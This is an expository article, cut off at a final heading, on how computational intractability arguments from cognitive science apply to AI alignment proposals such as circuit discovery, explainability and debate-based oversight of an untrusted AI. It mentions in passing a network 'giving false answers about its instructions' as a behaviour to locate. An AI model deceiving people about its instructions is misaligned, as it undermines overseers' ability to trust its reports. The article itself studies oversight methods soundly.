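# Using computational intractability arguments to rule AI alignment strategies in or out

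## What an intractability argument is

An intractability argument is an attempt to show that a proposed method will fail because carrying it out would take more computing time than anyone will ever have. Cognitive scientists have long used such arguments against theories of the mind. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, now use them against proposals for inspecting, verifying and supervising those systems.

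One such proposal is to find the smallest part of a neural network that produces some behaviour, such as giving false answers about its instructions, and then to study or remove that part. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what goes on inside networks, use the word "circuit" for a subset of a network's units that they propose is responsible for a behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a recent example of this work, covers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. A critic could object that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no fast method can succeed on every network unless fast methods also exist for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

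The critic's argument has four steps:

1. State the proposal as a computational problem. Here: given a network, an input and a number s, does some circuit of at most s units give the same output as the whole network?
2. Prove that problem hard, as complexity theorists have done for several versions of this one.
3. Add a premise linking the formal problem to the real task: whoever carries out the proposal must solve this very problem, for the networks that matter and at their size.
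4. Conclude that the proposal fails.

Once others have checked the proof, there is little left to dispute about it. Most of the disagreement is about the linking premise, which is partly a claim about engineering and partly about what the team wants. The team might be content with a small circuit rather than the smallest, or might only ever meet networks on which the search is easy. In *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij (2018) quotes a compact version of the whole argument from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues. Their linking premise is that the computations in a model of cognition must be tractable in the world where people live, and not only in a small experiment. They conclude, "This eliminates NP-hard models".

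Some researchers instead use complexity theory to recommend a scheme. They consider an overseer who can do only a modest amount of checking and is helped by a far more capable AI system that the overseer does not trust. A theorist can work out which questions the overseer could settle correctly under different rules for their exchange, and prefer the rules that cover the largest class of questions. Advocates of debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, recommend it partly on this ground. Their argument also depends on a linking premise, that real systems will behave enough like the ideal debaters in the theorem.

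### Problems, instances and running time

A computational problem specifies the correct output for every possible input, and an instance is one particular input. Complexity theorists mostly study problems with yes/no answers. For example, Clique is the problem of deciding whether a group contains k people who are all friends with one another, and an instance of it is a particular list of friendships together with a value of k. In complexity theory, hardness is a property of problems rather than of single instances, because a program could store the answer to any single instance in advance. Complexity theorists therefore study how the work grows as instances get larger.

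The size of an instance, n, is roughly the length of its description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that 60 binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A program that looks for a factor of such a number by trying every smaller one has an input of length only 60 but an impractical amount of work to do.

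An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes/no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. Theorists usually call a problem intractable if it has no such algorithm. The table shows why they draw the line there. It compares n² steps with 2ⁿ steps on a machine doing 10,000 steps a second, the speed used in a similar comparison in van Rooij's slides, and on one doing a billion.

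| n | n² steps, 10,000 a second | 2ⁿ steps, 10,000 a second | 2ⁿ steps, a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 seconds | 1.75 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 0.25 seconds | about 3,600 years | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 second | about 4 × 10¹⁸ years | about 4 × 10¹³ years |

The faster machine is 100,000 times as fast, but in the same running time it raises the n that the exponential algorithm can handle by less than 17. A neural network with 100 units is very small.

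Intractability is a weaker condition than undecidability. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that gives the right answer on every input, however long it runs. An example is Alan Turing's Halting Problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. The intractable problems discussed here can be solved by an algorithm, but it takes too long.

### Finding, checking and NP

Many problems that seem to need exponential time have solutions that are easy to check. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than going through all the groups of 300, and there are far too many of those. But if someone gives you 300 names, you can check them by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

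The list of names is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm a "yes" in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers all have such certificates. It includes everything in P, because a checker who can solve the problem alone doesn't need the certificate. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers, and nobody knows a kind of short, easily checked proof that works for every group lacking 300 mutual friends. Checking a certificate is also the simplest form of the arrangement between overseer and AI system described above, and the overseer doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the names.

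Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B would give a fast method for A. For example, Clique reduces to Vertex Cover, which is the problem of deciding, given some points, lines joining some pairs of them, and a number k, whether you can choose k points so that every line has at least one chosen end. The reduction represents each person as a point and draws a line between every two people who are *not* friends. Then 300 people are all friends with one another exactly when no line joins two of them, which means that every line has at least one end among the other people. So the group has 300 mutual friends if and only if the drawing has a cover made up of all but 300 of the people.

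A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin found the first examples in the early 1970s, among them SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under some assignment of true and false to its variables. Since then, a single reduction has been enough to show that another problem is NP-hard, as long as it goes from a known NP-hard problem to the new one. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would mean that every problem in NP is also in P.

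Some questions relevant to safety appear to be harder still. One is whether there *exists* a small circuit that matches the network *for all* possible inputs. This question is in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. Such questions seem harder than those in NP because even someone who had the right circuit would still have to confirm a claim about exponentially many inputs. Each further switch between "exists" and "for all" moves a question up one level. PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, contains the whole hierarchy. Many questions about who wins a game are in PSPACE, because having a winning strategy means that there is a move such that, for all replies, there is a further move, and so on. This is why PSPACE comes up in connection with debate.

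### The worst case, the average case and small parameters

All the running times so far are worst-case times, meaning the time taken on the slowest instance of each size n. A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance correctly, even if most instances are easy. The clique question, for example, is trivial for a group where nobody has any friends. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which requires instances drawn from a stated probability distribution to be hard with substantial probability. Cryptographers need it because a cipher is useless if it resists attack for only a few keys. NP-hardness does not by itself establish average-case hardness, and a claim of average-case hardness is meaningful only if it specifies the distribution.

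A hard problem can also become manageable when some quantity in it is small, and Vertex Cover is the standard example. Finding a cover of k = 10 points among n = 1,000 by trying every set of ten means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. A better method starts with any line that has no chosen end yet. At least one of its ends must be in the cover, so the method tries each in turn, continuing with one fewer point left to choose. The search splits in two at most k times in a row, so it has at most 2ᵏ branches. Each branch takes about n steps, for a total of roughly 2ᵏ·n. For k = 10 that is about a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second on the faster machine in the table. For k = 60 it is about 10²¹ steps, which take more than 36,000 years.

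Problems like this are fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), meaning that an algorithm solves them in time f(k) times a polynomial in n, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but depends only on the parameter k. An algorithm that takes nᵏ steps does not qualify, because k is in the exponent of n. Clique is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of friends, and theorists believe that W[1]-hard problems are not FPT for the chosen parameter. The reduction given earlier does not avoid this difficulty. It turns a search for 10 friends among 1,000 people into a search for a cover of 990 points, so the factor f(k) becomes 2⁹⁹⁰, which is far too large to be practical.

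A statement that a problem "is fixed-parameter tractable" or "is W[1]-hard" is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is treated as small. Whether that quantity is small in a given network or mind has to be measured.

### What the results take for granted

Hardness proofs of this kind are conditional, mainly on P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. This claim was still unproved on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow published his Facebook example. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe it. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives two reasons for believing it, though he does not offer either as a proof. One is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for SAT and failed. The other, which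 he finds more persuasive, is that such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that build up polynomials by addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that P ≠ NP remains open because such calculations may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so a limit on them need not apply to programs. He and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how soon it will be proved. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), after the same run of results, that he now feels a proof "is not far".

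Even if the P versus NP question were settled, the critic's linking premise would still be open to dispute. If P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithms for NP-complete problems might still be too slow to use. Fortnow remarks that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could do well on the problems people care about.

Results about parameters also assume that FPT ≠ W[1], and one argument for that assumption has recently failed. The argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectured that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT in which each clause has three variables, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. If that were true, no algorithm could find cliques of size k in time f(k) times a fixed power of the input size, and FPT ≠ W[1] would follow. In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm that also counts the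 solutions. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes, disproving a hypothesis does not disprove its consequences, so FPT ≠ W[1] remains a conjecture. The result does not refute P ≠ NP either, because the new running time is still far more than polynomial. The algorithm also makes no difference in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that a computer could hold.

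In the same month, Williams (2026) refuted two other widely held conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The first was that no algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, could beat n² steps by any fixed amount in the exponent. Williams solved it in n^1.9992 steps. The second conjecture set a similar limit of n³ for APSP, the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, which now takes n^2.9995 steps. Both problems were already known to be in P, so no NP-hardness result depends on these conjectures. Gasarch had observed two years earlier, in a note he posted only after these results, that the evidence for the conjectures was mostly failed attempts to find faster algorithms, with no supporting theorem like Cook and Levin's. An intractability argument that assumes P ≠ NP is better supported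 than one that assumes a finer hypothesis about exact running times, so it is worth checking which assumption an argument makes.

The remaining assumption connects the mathematics to physical machines. Theorists define P using the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, whereas neural networks run on other hardware. According to the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds put forward in 1965, a problem is feasible if and only if some reasonable machine can solve it in polynomial time. "Reasonable" machines are ones that can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown. For example, a Turing machine can simulate the usual model of a modern computer, but the running time is roughly cubed. If every machine that anyone can build is reasonable in this sense, none is exponentially faster than a Turing machine, and a proof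 about Turing machines also applies to the computers in a data centre.

The thesis is an empirical conjecture, and it is crude in extreme cases. It classes an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps as feasible and one that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps as infeasible. Yet for n = 1,000,000, the second algorithm takes only two steps, while an n² algorithm takes a trillion.

Quantum computers are the most likely exception. Peter Shor's algorithm factors whole numbers on a quantum computer in polynomial time, and no one has published a method that does so on an ordinary machine. But nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, and theorists do not expect quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof from November 2026 that rules out one family of large quantum speedups, those for yes/no properties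 of enormous strings of random bits. The known quantum method for plain search through 2ⁿ possibilities needs about 2^(n/2) steps. If a quantum computer ran each step as fast as an ordinary one, the last row of the table would move up to the row above it, and a problem with n = 200 would take as long as one with n = 100 does now.

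## How cognitive scientists use intractability to reject theories

Most intractability arguments in cognitive science concern computational-level theories, which specify the function the mind computes, that is, which output goes with each input. This is one of three levels of theory that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. An algorithmic-level theory specifies the steps that lead from input to output, and an implementational-level theory specifies how neurons carry out those steps. For example, two psychologists might agree that a shopper adds up the prices in a basket but disagree, at the algorithmic level, about whether the shopper starts with the pounds or the pence.

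Intractability arguments apply at the computational level. A hardness proof for a function covers every algorithm that computes it, so a critic can use the proof without knowing which algorithm the brain runs.

Critics want such a tool because so many functions fit the behavioural data. Suppose that people sort objects into two categories using 20 yes/no features. There are 1,048,576 possible objects. An experiment that tests 1,000 of them, without measurement error, leaves 2^1,047,576 functions that fit all the data. Most of these are absurd, but *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (van Rooij, 2015) points out that many wrong theories look plausible given the evidence. Theorists have therefore looked for further constraints. The psychologist John Anderson proposed rationality, which favours functions that would serve people's goals well in their environment.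 Early cognitive scientists, following Turing, required only that some algorithm compute the function, however slowly, which is a much weaker requirement than tractability.

### From a hardness proof to a rejected theory

The standard argument starts with a capacity φ that people have, such as recognising faces. A theorist proposes that having φ consists in computing a function f. But f is intractable, so no brain could compute it on inputs of ordinary size. Since people do have φ, f misdescribes it.

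Strictly, one other possibility is that φ has no computational explanation at all. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) note this in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, though they regard it as close to blasphemy for anyone who gives such explanations. In *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij (2003) says that if tractable descriptions of human abilities kept failing over the long run, this would support people who doubt that the mind computes.

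The argument depends on the premise that people have the capacity being explained, which is easy to overlook because it is so obvious. We know that people recognise faces, so a proof that the proposed function is intractable counts against the proposal without casting doubt on the capacity. Alignment researchers often don't know whether their task can be done. Nobody has yet guaranteed that a powerful AI system is safe, so a hardness proof might mean that the task was badly described or that it cannot be done.

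The inference also assumes that brains are not exponentially faster than ordinary computers. A common objection is that brains work in parallel. Van Rooij replies that S processors divide the running time by at most S, so the number of processors would have to grow exponentially to cancel exponential growth in the work. Even if each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons searched its own share of 2ⁿ possibilities, the largest manageable n would rise by only about 36.

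The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave a classic argument of this type in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. He argued against an idealisation common in philosophy and economics, that a rational person will "make all and only deductively sound inferences" that seem appropriate from their beliefs. A contradiction follows from a logical formula exactly when no assignment of true and false makes the formula true, so someone who could always tell what follows from a set of beliefs could also solve every instance of SAT. The obvious method is to try every combination of true and false, but beliefs built from 100 simple statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check. If the beliefs use "all" and "some" freely, the problem is undecidable. Cherniak concluded that people lack the capacity that ideal rationality attributes to them.

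Cherniak instead proposed minimal rationality, under which a person makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate. He admitted that this is only a necessary condition for rationality. It does not specify which inferences people make, so it is not yet a function, and nobody can prove it tractable or intractable.

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in the 1990s that, because checking a set of beliefs for consistency is NP-hard, psychologists should give up logic-based accounts of everyday reasoning altogether. The computer scientist Hector Levesque accepted the same hardness results but concluded that the logic needed adjusting. Van Rooij sides with Levesque because showing that one function is intractable does not refute the whole framework used to express it. Bayesian inference, the framework Oaksford and Chater prefer, also has intractable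 functions. So do connectionist theories, which model the mind as a neural network, and even theories built on simple heuristics become intractable when theorists scale them up from toy examples. Van Rooij concludes that intractability is common in very general frameworks and is therefore a weak argument for choosing one over another.

### The Tractable Cognition thesis and its two versions

These arguments rest on the Tractable Cognition thesis, which holds that human cognitive capacities can only be functions computable with realistic resources. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) defends this thesis as a way to narrow the space of possible theories. To apply it, a theorist has to decide what "realistic" means.

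Cognitive scientists usually call a function tractable if some algorithm computes it in polynomial time. Van Rooij uses the name P-Cognition thesis for the claim that all cognitive capacities are tractable in this sense. Marcello Frixione argued for it explicitly in 2001, and many others have relied on it, including Gigerenzer and colleagues in the argument quoted earlier. If the thesis is true and P ≠ NP, proving that a theory's function is NP-hard is enough to reject the theory.

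Van Rooij objects that the P-Cognition thesis would also reject true theories. Polynomial time limits how the number of steps grows with the size of the whole input, but the parts of a cognitive input often differ greatly in size. A person might weigh hundreds of facts with only a few conflicts among them. If the number of steps grows exponentially only with the number of conflicts, the person could compute an NP-hard function quickly, and a psychologist who applied the P-Cognition thesis would discard a correct description of what that person does.

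The FPT-Cognition thesis holds that cognitive capacities are among the functions that are fixed-parameter tractable for one or more parameters that are small in practice. Every function that passes the P-Cognition test also passes this one, as do some NP-hard functions. A function that is W[1]-hard for those parameters still fails, assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

A critic who accepts the FPT-Cognition thesis cannot reject a theory with an NP-hardness proof alone. The critic must also show that the theory's function remains hard whichever plausibly small quantity, or combination of such quantities, is taken as the parameter.

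The thesis loses some precision because "small in practice" has no formal definition. Any decidable problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input, and van Rooij worded the thesis to exclude that trivial case. Whether a parameter k is small enough depends on the function f(k) in the running time and on the values k takes in real life. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) likewise warns that calling fixed-parameter tractable problems efficiently solvable takes some judgement, although f(k) grows at a reasonable rate for most known algorithms for such problems. Van Rooij accepts that the thesis is not a litmus test and recommends it as a reason to find out which quantities make a problem hard.

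Some psychologists object that even polynomial time is too permissive a limit. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt, who study simple decision rules, wrote that anything needing more than about n² steps for an input of size n seems excessively complicated for a person. Van Rooij answers that an algorithm can be faster than that even if its running time has an exponential part. With k = 10, for example, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ + n steps is faster than one that takes n² steps for every n above 32.

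### An example: Thagard's coherence theory

The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that many kinds of thinking, from choosing a scientific hypothesis to reaching a verdict, consist of making one's beliefs cohere. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1998) formalizes this idea as a function and proves that computing the function is NP-hard.

The input is a set of elements, usually propositions, with constraints between some pairs of them. A positive constraint joins two elements that fit together, such as a hypothesis and an observation that it explains. A negative constraint joins two that conflict. Each constraint has a weight w, a positive whole number. The output is a division of the elements into a set A of accepted ones and a set R of rejected ones. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements in the same set, and a negative constraint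 if it puts them in different sets. The function picks the division with the greatest coherence:

Coh(A, R) = the sum of w(p, q) over all pairs (p, q) whose constraint the division satisfies.

Suppose a juror is considering three propositions: that the defendant's fingerprints are on a safe (F), that the defendant opened the safe (D), and that someone else did (E). D explains F well, so a positive constraint of weight 2 links them. E explains F less well, so their positive constraint has weight 1. D and E conflict, so they have a negative constraint of weight 3. Accepting F and D and rejecting E scores 2 + 3 = 5. Accepting F and E and rejecting D scores 1 + 3 = 4, and accepting all three scores 3. Rejecting F and D and accepting E also scores 5, because swapping the accepted and rejected propositions never changes which constraints hold. Thagard deals with this by adding a principle that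 favours accepting propositions that report observations. F reports an observation, so the juror should accept F and D and believe that the defendant opened the safe.

Three propositions can be divided in only eight ways, but n propositions can be divided in 2ⁿ ways. The hardness proof is a reduction from Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing points into two groups so that the lines between the groups have the greatest total weight. The reduction turns each point into an element and each line into a negative constraint, so the best division is the same for both problems.

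Under the P-Cognition thesis, this would rule out Thagard's theory. Van Rooij examined where the difficulty comes from. If all the constraints are positive, accepting everything satisfies them all. Even with many negative constraints, the problem is easy when some division satisfies every constraint. You accept any one element, and the constraints then determine whether to accept or reject its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. So finding the most coherent view is hard only when the constraints among someone's beliefs can't all be satisfied together.

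The number of negative constraints also works as a parameter. Van Rooij proved that if there are k of them among n elements, an algorithm can find the best division in roughly 2ᵏ·n³ steps. One such algorithm picks one end of each negative constraint and tries both accepting and rejecting it. For each of the up to 2ᵏ combinations, a polynomial-time method can settle the rest. With 100 elements and 10 negative constraints, this takes about a billion steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 2¹⁰⁰ divisions. Under the FPT-Cognition thesis, Thagard's theory therefore survives for people with few negative constraints to resolve. Whether people usually have few is an empirical question.

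Van Rooij found that the problem is also fixed-parameter tractable for a second parameter, the amount of coherence c that a division must reach. This result is less useful to a defender of the theory, because some division always satisfies constraints carrying at least half the total weight. In a large network, any target that is not trivially reachable is therefore large.

The juror may face a different problem, because a juror only has to know whether the most coherent division puts the proposition that the defendant is innocent among the accepted ones. Van Rooij formulated two versions of this question and pointed out that the hardness of the general problem doesn't automatically make either version hard. The thesis lists the complexity of both as an open question. Thagard therefore went further than the proof supported when he described coherence problems as inherently intractable.

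### Revising a theory, and proving that the revision works

Thagard kept the function and suggested that people compute it approximately. According to van Rooij and colleagues, a theorist cannot rescue an intractable function this way, because a heuristic for it computes a different function. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* makes the same objection specifically to Thagard's theory. Another suggestion is that people merely behave "as if" they computed the function. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of "as if"-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) examine the five most sensible meanings of that phrase and conclude that none avoids the tractability requirement.

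Van Rooij and colleagues recommend instead that a theorist who finds that f is intractable should replace it with a different function, and then prove that the new function is tractable. They think Cherniak and Gigerenzer were right to revise the theories they criticised. But both suggested, without proof, that the problem was demanding perfection, and that inferences better than guesses, or choices that are good enough, would be tractable.

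Variants of SAT show why the proof matters. In each variant, the formula is a list of clauses, such as "a is false or b is true", and a clause is true if at least one of its parts is true. The variants below relax the requirement that every clause be true, restrict which clauses are allowed, or do both.

| Problem | What a solver must do | Tractable? |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Decide whether some assignment makes every clause true | No |
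| Guess-SAT | Answer the same question correctly more often than a coin toss | No |
| MAX-SAT | Find an assignment that makes as many clauses true as possible | No |
| Good-enough-SAT | Find an assignment that makes at least λ clauses true | No |
| 2-SAT | SAT with at most two variables in each clause | Yes |
| 2-MAX-SAT | MAX-SAT with at most two variables in each clause | No |
| 2-good-enough-SAT | Good-enough-SAT with at most two variables in each clause | Yes, if λ is fairly small |

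2-SAT is easy even though every clause must be satisfied. A clause with two variables, "a or b", means "if not a, then b", so a solver can follow chains of these implications and check whether any variable and its negation imply each other. Good-enough-SAT requires only that at least λ clauses be satisfied, but it is still hard in general because it is identical to SAT when λ equals the number of clauses. It becomes trivial when λ is low enough, because each clause is true under any given assignment or its exact reverse, so one of the two must satisfy at least half the clauses. Restricting clauses to two variables does not always make the problem easy either, since 2-MAX-SAT is hard, but combining that restriction with a modest target does.

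The entry for guess-SAT assumes both that P ≠ NP and that random choices do not let polynomial-time algorithms solve more problems. It also holds only if the solver must beat a coin toss by some fixed margin. A solver can easily achieve a margin that shrinks exponentially as the formula grows by testing one random assignment, answering "yes" if it satisfies the formula, and otherwise tossing a coin with a very slight bias towards "no".

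A revision can also leave the old theory mostly intact. Van Rooij distinguishes theories that give wrong outputs for the inputs people deal with from theories that give the right outputs for all of those inputs but also cover inputs people cannot handle. The second kind is an overgeneralisation, which can be fixed by narrowing the theory's domain. A tractable function stays tractable on any smaller domain, so extending an intractable function to a larger domain cannot make it tractable. A theorist can therefore start from an intractable theory and look for the widest part of its domain on which it is tractable. So the standard conclusion that f misdescribes φ could mean only that f's domain is too wide, and a hardness proof does not show which inputs to remove.

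### Handing the hard problem to evolution

A revision may be tractable because someone or something else has already done the hard part. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, make this criticism of three well-known alternatives to classical rationality. On the classical view, people choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is intractable in general. The alternatives are:

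- Resource rationality, on which people make the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the cost of thinking about it.
- The adaptive toolbox, Gigerenzer's theory that people rely on a collection of simple heuristics suited to their surroundings.
- Massive modularity, on which the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each using only a small part of the available information.

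Finding the best trade-off is at least as hard as the original problem, and something has to match the heuristics to the right situations and design the modules. Supporters of all three approaches say evolution does this. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, who developed resource rationality, write that evolution has already found a good mechanism for most decisions.

Rich and colleagues state evolution's job as a computational problem. The input includes a set S of situations, a function p that gives the organism's perception of each situation, a score m between 0 and 1 for each action in each situation, and a class of permitted architectures, such as all adaptive toolboxes. There is also a minimum score v and a maximum cost d. The task is to find an architecture C in the permitted class such that

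(1/|S|) · Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v, summing over all situations s in S, and cost(C) ≤ d.

The architecture must stay within its resource limits and choose well enough on average. The minimum v need not be high, so the problem does not require evolution to produce an optimal architecture.

They prove that this problem is NP-hard for each of the three approaches, even though the resulting architectures are easy to run. The reductions are from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of choosing triples from a list so that every item in a collection belongs to exactly one chosen triple. The problem is tractable for classical rationality, because the same short program, which searches through all the actions and picks the best one, can be used in every environment. But the organism then has to carry out that intractable search each time it acts.

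Rich and colleagues answer the objection that evolution is not an algorithm with a goal by arguing that mutation and selection form a randomised search, which is subject to the same limits as other tractable computation. But their result has a gap. The theorems rule out a process that reliably finds a good architecture for *every* possible environment, whereas evolution had to succeed only in the environments that existed, and even there most species died out. Rich and colleagues come close to conceding this when they speculate that the world may be "friendly" to both cognition and evolution because it tends to present solvable tasks. They add that this suggests where to look for an explanation but does not yet provide one.

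The criticism also applies to engineering. If a proposed method of supervising AI systems runs efficiently only after someone has found the right set of rules or division of labour, the resources it needs include those used in that search.

### Whether polynomial time is the right boundary

In *Descriptive complexity, computational tractability, and the logical and cognitive foundations of mathematics*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar gives two reasons for doubting that complexity classes can mark the limits of human ability. First, the classes describe how the work grows as inputs increase without limit, but people deal only with inputs up to a certain size, and an NP-hard function may be manageable up to that size. Second, the classes depend on the best possible algorithm for each problem, whereas people solving mathematical problems use diagrams, learned routines and other methods that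 may be far from the best.

The first reason helps only when inputs are very small. Van Rooij calculates that an exponential search running at 1,000 steps a second already takes 12 days for n = 30. The inputs to vision or belief formation are usually larger in real life than in laboratory tasks. Pantsar calls this a legitimate concern but treats it as a reason to find out how large the inputs to each capacity are.

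The second reason is that P may include too much. If people use poor algorithms, then some problems in P are also beyond them, so a proof that a function is in P does not show that people can compute it. Pantsar would keep the P-Cognition thesis as a guideline rather than a strict limit, and observes that cognitive scientists mostly work this way already, since they still use many theories that they know to be NP-hard.

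The logician Jakub Szymanik has suggested that for everyday language the boundary may lie at NP. Finding out whether "At least half the guests all know one another" is true of a large party requires solving an instance of Clique. English speakers still understand the sentence easily, and can check it if someone names the right guests. Pantsar reports Szymanik's view that people can often verify such sentences indirectly, by inferring them from other sentences. A boundary at NP makes sense for checking or understanding, but would be too generous for a capacity that requires people to find the answer unaided.

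Some of the evidence comes from experiments. *Tractability and the computational mind*, an overview by Szymanik and Rineke Verbrugge, covers work on how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about one another. It describes several cases where the P-Cognition thesis fails and fixed-parameter tractability accounts for what people can do. In one social reasoning case, though, the tasks people find harder are not the ones with higher computational complexity. One would expect this mismatch if, as Pantsar argues, people do not use the best algorithms.

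## The case against interpretability proposals: finding circuits is hard

Some of the researchers who had tested theories of the mind for tractability went on to ask how much computation it takes to explain a mind. Todd Wareham, who worked with van Rooij on intractable psychological theories, co-wrote most of the papers that applied the method to the study of neural networks.

Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How hard is cognitive science?*, imagine a scientist who has an error-free list of situations and a system's behaviour in each. The scientist wants to describe a function that fits the list, using a given scientific language and at most K symbols, so that the description fits into an article or a book. Without the length limit, the problem is uncomputable for some languages, meaning that no algorithm always gives the right answer. With the limit it is computable, but for some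 languages it is still intractable, even if every function that the language can describe is tractable. A scientist who happens to find a fitting description can check it quickly. The same results hold for finding the system's algorithm instead of its function.

The problem stays intractable even if the system has few internal states and follows simple rules, or if the description only has to fit half the data. The uncomputability result, however, depends on a language that rules out trivial descriptions. If the language allows lookup tables and there is no length limit, the scientist can produce a function that fits by copying the data into a table.

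Rich and colleagues advise cognitive scientists to stop looking for a fixed procedure that generates explanations and to tolerate many approaches. This advice is better read as a warning against trusting any one procedure, because adding approaches does not overcome exponential growth, for the same reason that adding processors does not.

### Access to the inside of a network

Someone who has only a log of an AI system's answers is in the position of this imaginary scientist. Interpretability researchers can also read every weight in a network, change any unit and run the network again, but this access may not make the problem easy.

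Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) tested that expectation in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*. They considered a hypothetical researcher who has a neural network, a stimulus, a behaviour and a systematic way of experimenting, and who must find a circuit sufficient to produce the behaviour. They proved that this task is intractable even if the researcher has a complete wiring diagram and can observe and intervene without restriction. But they modelled biological networks as general graphs, so their proofs did not cover the networks that AI developers use.

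In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) extended the intractability argument to artificial neural networks. They collected statements from neuroscientists and AI researchers who expect these networks to be easier to understand than brains because everything in them is visible, and called this belief folklore. They then proved that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard in a multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of artificial network.

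A multilayer perceptron consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant called its bias. It passes on the result if positive and zero otherwise. In the proofs, the last unit turns its total into 1 for yes or 0 for no. A circuit keeps all the connections among the units it includes.

### Earlier results on explaining single decisions

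Researchers in explainable AI had meanwhile started using complexity theory to study which input features account for a network's decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a hypothetical journal where a machine-learning system accepts or rejects papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, or for a sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, such as being over ten pages long in a font smaller than 11 points.

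Barceló and colleagues proposed calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if questions about why it gave a particular output are computationally easier to answer. One such question asks for the smallest change to an input that would change the output. Finding it takes polynomial time for decision trees and for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, but is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. Another asks for the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of input features that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. Finding this takes polynomial time for perceptrons but is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, for multilayer perceptrons.

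These results match the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. Another of their results fits that view less well, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, the standard example of a model that people can read. Anyone can find a sufficient reason in a tree by listing the tests on the path from its root to a decision. The task is hard only when the reason must be the *smallest* one. So an NP-hardness result about smallest explanations does not show that people cannot understand a model.

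In 2024 Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Guy Katz extended this work from local explanations, which concern one decision, to global ones, which must hold for every possible input. One drawback is that a global sufficient reason often includes nearly every feature, because it can leave out only features that never make any difference (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026, *Unifying Formal Explanations*).

### The questions a researcher might ask about circuits

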